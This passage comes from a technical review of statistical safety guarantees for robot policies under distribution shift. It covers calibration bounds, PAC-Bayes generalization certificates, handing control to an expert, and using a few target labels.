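Singh and colleagues say the bound held under four shifts, but the table lists only three besides the noise, and under each of these about one split in five exceeded the limit. The calibrated range of σ ended at 0.20. Beyond that, the violation rate rose gradually, to 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. They therefore recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot is likely to meet. This is sensible for a setting the engineers control, such as σ, but much harder to do for the contents of a building.

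The choice of score also matters. The policy's own confidence and the disagreement among the candidate movements take little compute to calculate, but both correlated at 0.98 with σ, the amount of noise the engineers had added, and hardly at all with violations. When the candidate movements came from the policy's own randomness instead, both scores carried some information about safety, but the trained predictor was still better.

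### Guarantees for new environments from the same family

A robot's owners may want to know how it will do in buildings it has never entered, before they have any data from them. Majumdar and colleagues give a guarantee for this case, provided that the new buildings come from the same environment family as the training ones. They use PAC-Bayes theory, so the robot draws its policy from a distribution P that it learned from N environments. The starting distribution P₀ must not depend on those environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

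expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

If the cost is 1 when the robot collides in an environment and 0 otherwise, the formula limits the violation rate per environment. With 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, a tighter version of the formula guaranteed that a ground robot would get through at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision, on average. For a drone, the guarantee was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. That agrees with the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to test it closely.

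The limit remains valid even if P₀ suits the new environments badly, though it becomes looser. An operator could therefore use what the robot learned in one family of environments as P₀ for another, and certify the result with environments from the new family. Suppose the robot trains in 100 of these, and after training it collides in none of them and its KL is 5. With δ = 5%, the tighter formula limits the collision rate in further environments from that family to about 10%. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) similarly uses generative models to obtain P₀ and a limited number of real environments to obtain the certificate.

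Very low collision rates still take many environments to certify. Even if the policy has not moved from P₀ and never collides in training, certifying a rate of 0.1% with δ = 1% takes about 9,900 environments. These must also be independent draws from the family, so a thousand floor plans by one architect would not support a guarantee for offices in general.

Majumdar and colleagues also allow the new environments to come from a different distribution, as long as its KL divergence from the training distribution is at most B:

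expected cost in new environments ≤ B + average over the training distribution of e^(cost − 1)

In this form, the limit is at least 37%, even with no shift and no collisions, because e^(−1) is about 0.37. Adding a suitable constant to the cost before applying the formula improves the limit to B + ln(1 + 1.72p), where p is the collision rate in the training family. With p = 0.1% and B = 1%, the limit is about 1.2%. Most of that comes from B, and someone still has to justify its value.

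### What to do after refusing

Unlike a classifier, which can refuse an input by returning no answer, a moving robot has to do something. Stopping, often the obvious choice, isn't always safe, and neither is blocking insulin in the diabetes simulator. A robot that brakes on a polished floor relies on the same friction estimate that has just become doubtful. The fallback therefore needs separate evidence that it works in the target environment.

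*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that can hand control to an expert partway through a task. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the source, but only of the expert's states in the target. From these it builds a small set of "validators", policies that fit the source recordings but may act differently in the target. In the simplest version, the learner gives up control at the first state where any validator would choose a different action. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task.

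They tested a practical approximation in five simulated environments. The table gives the share of the reward gap between the learner and the expert that the combined system closed, and the share of source episodes in which the learner handed over unnecessarily.

| Environment | Change in the target | Gap closed (%) | Handovers in the source (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8 | 2.4 |
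| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98 | 6.2 |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89 | 2.4 |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61 | 3.5 |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51 | 1.6 |

These results are good if an expert is always available. However, a system that handed control to the expert at the start of every target episode would close the whole gap, so the figures do not show how much the learner still did itself. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift could make their system stop in nearly every episode.

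Milder shifts were harder to handle. When the walker kept 60% of its torque or had to walk in wind, handing over control closed only 11% to 14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode, it closed none, because the later states looked like those in the source environment. In a version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than not handing over at all. A person who takes over one second before a collision may be unable to prevent it, so the rule has to trigger while there is still time to recover.

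The validators also had to be able to disagree with the learner in unfamiliar states. For the walker, validators that were near-copies of the learner closed only 16% of the gap, while those trained to disagree on target data closed 51%. That data may not exist before deployment, since an expert must first have done the task in the new environment.

### What a few target labels buy

A few well-chosen labels can sometimes turn a rejection into an acceptance. In the two-wedge example, 30% of target moves fell where the boundary was uncertain. Suppose they are spread evenly across the wedges. Labeling a move in the middle of the uncertain range rules out half of the remaining angles, and each further label can halve the range again. After nine labels, the uncertain region holds about 0.06% of target moves, assuming that the labels contain no mistakes and that a straight line through the origin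 still separates safe moves from unsafe ones.

Labels can also help before anyone has seen the target distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that a learner can efficiently learn linear rules and refuse unfamiliar inputs, with no assumption about the source distribution, if it can query labels for inputs it selects. For a robot, engineers could stage the queried situations in a simulator or a test hall.

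Labels from outside the uncertain region can reveal a concept shift that every unlabelled test would miss. If the meaning of the yellow strips has changed and strips make up 2% of inputs, 60 randomly chosen labels have a 70% chance of including at least one strip. If somebody already suspects the strips, labelling a few of them is enough. Random labels also limit the target error directly, whatever λ and the divergence are. The 3/n limit for episodes without a violation applies here too, so a prior that is right about 300 randomly chosen target inputs has an error below about 1%.
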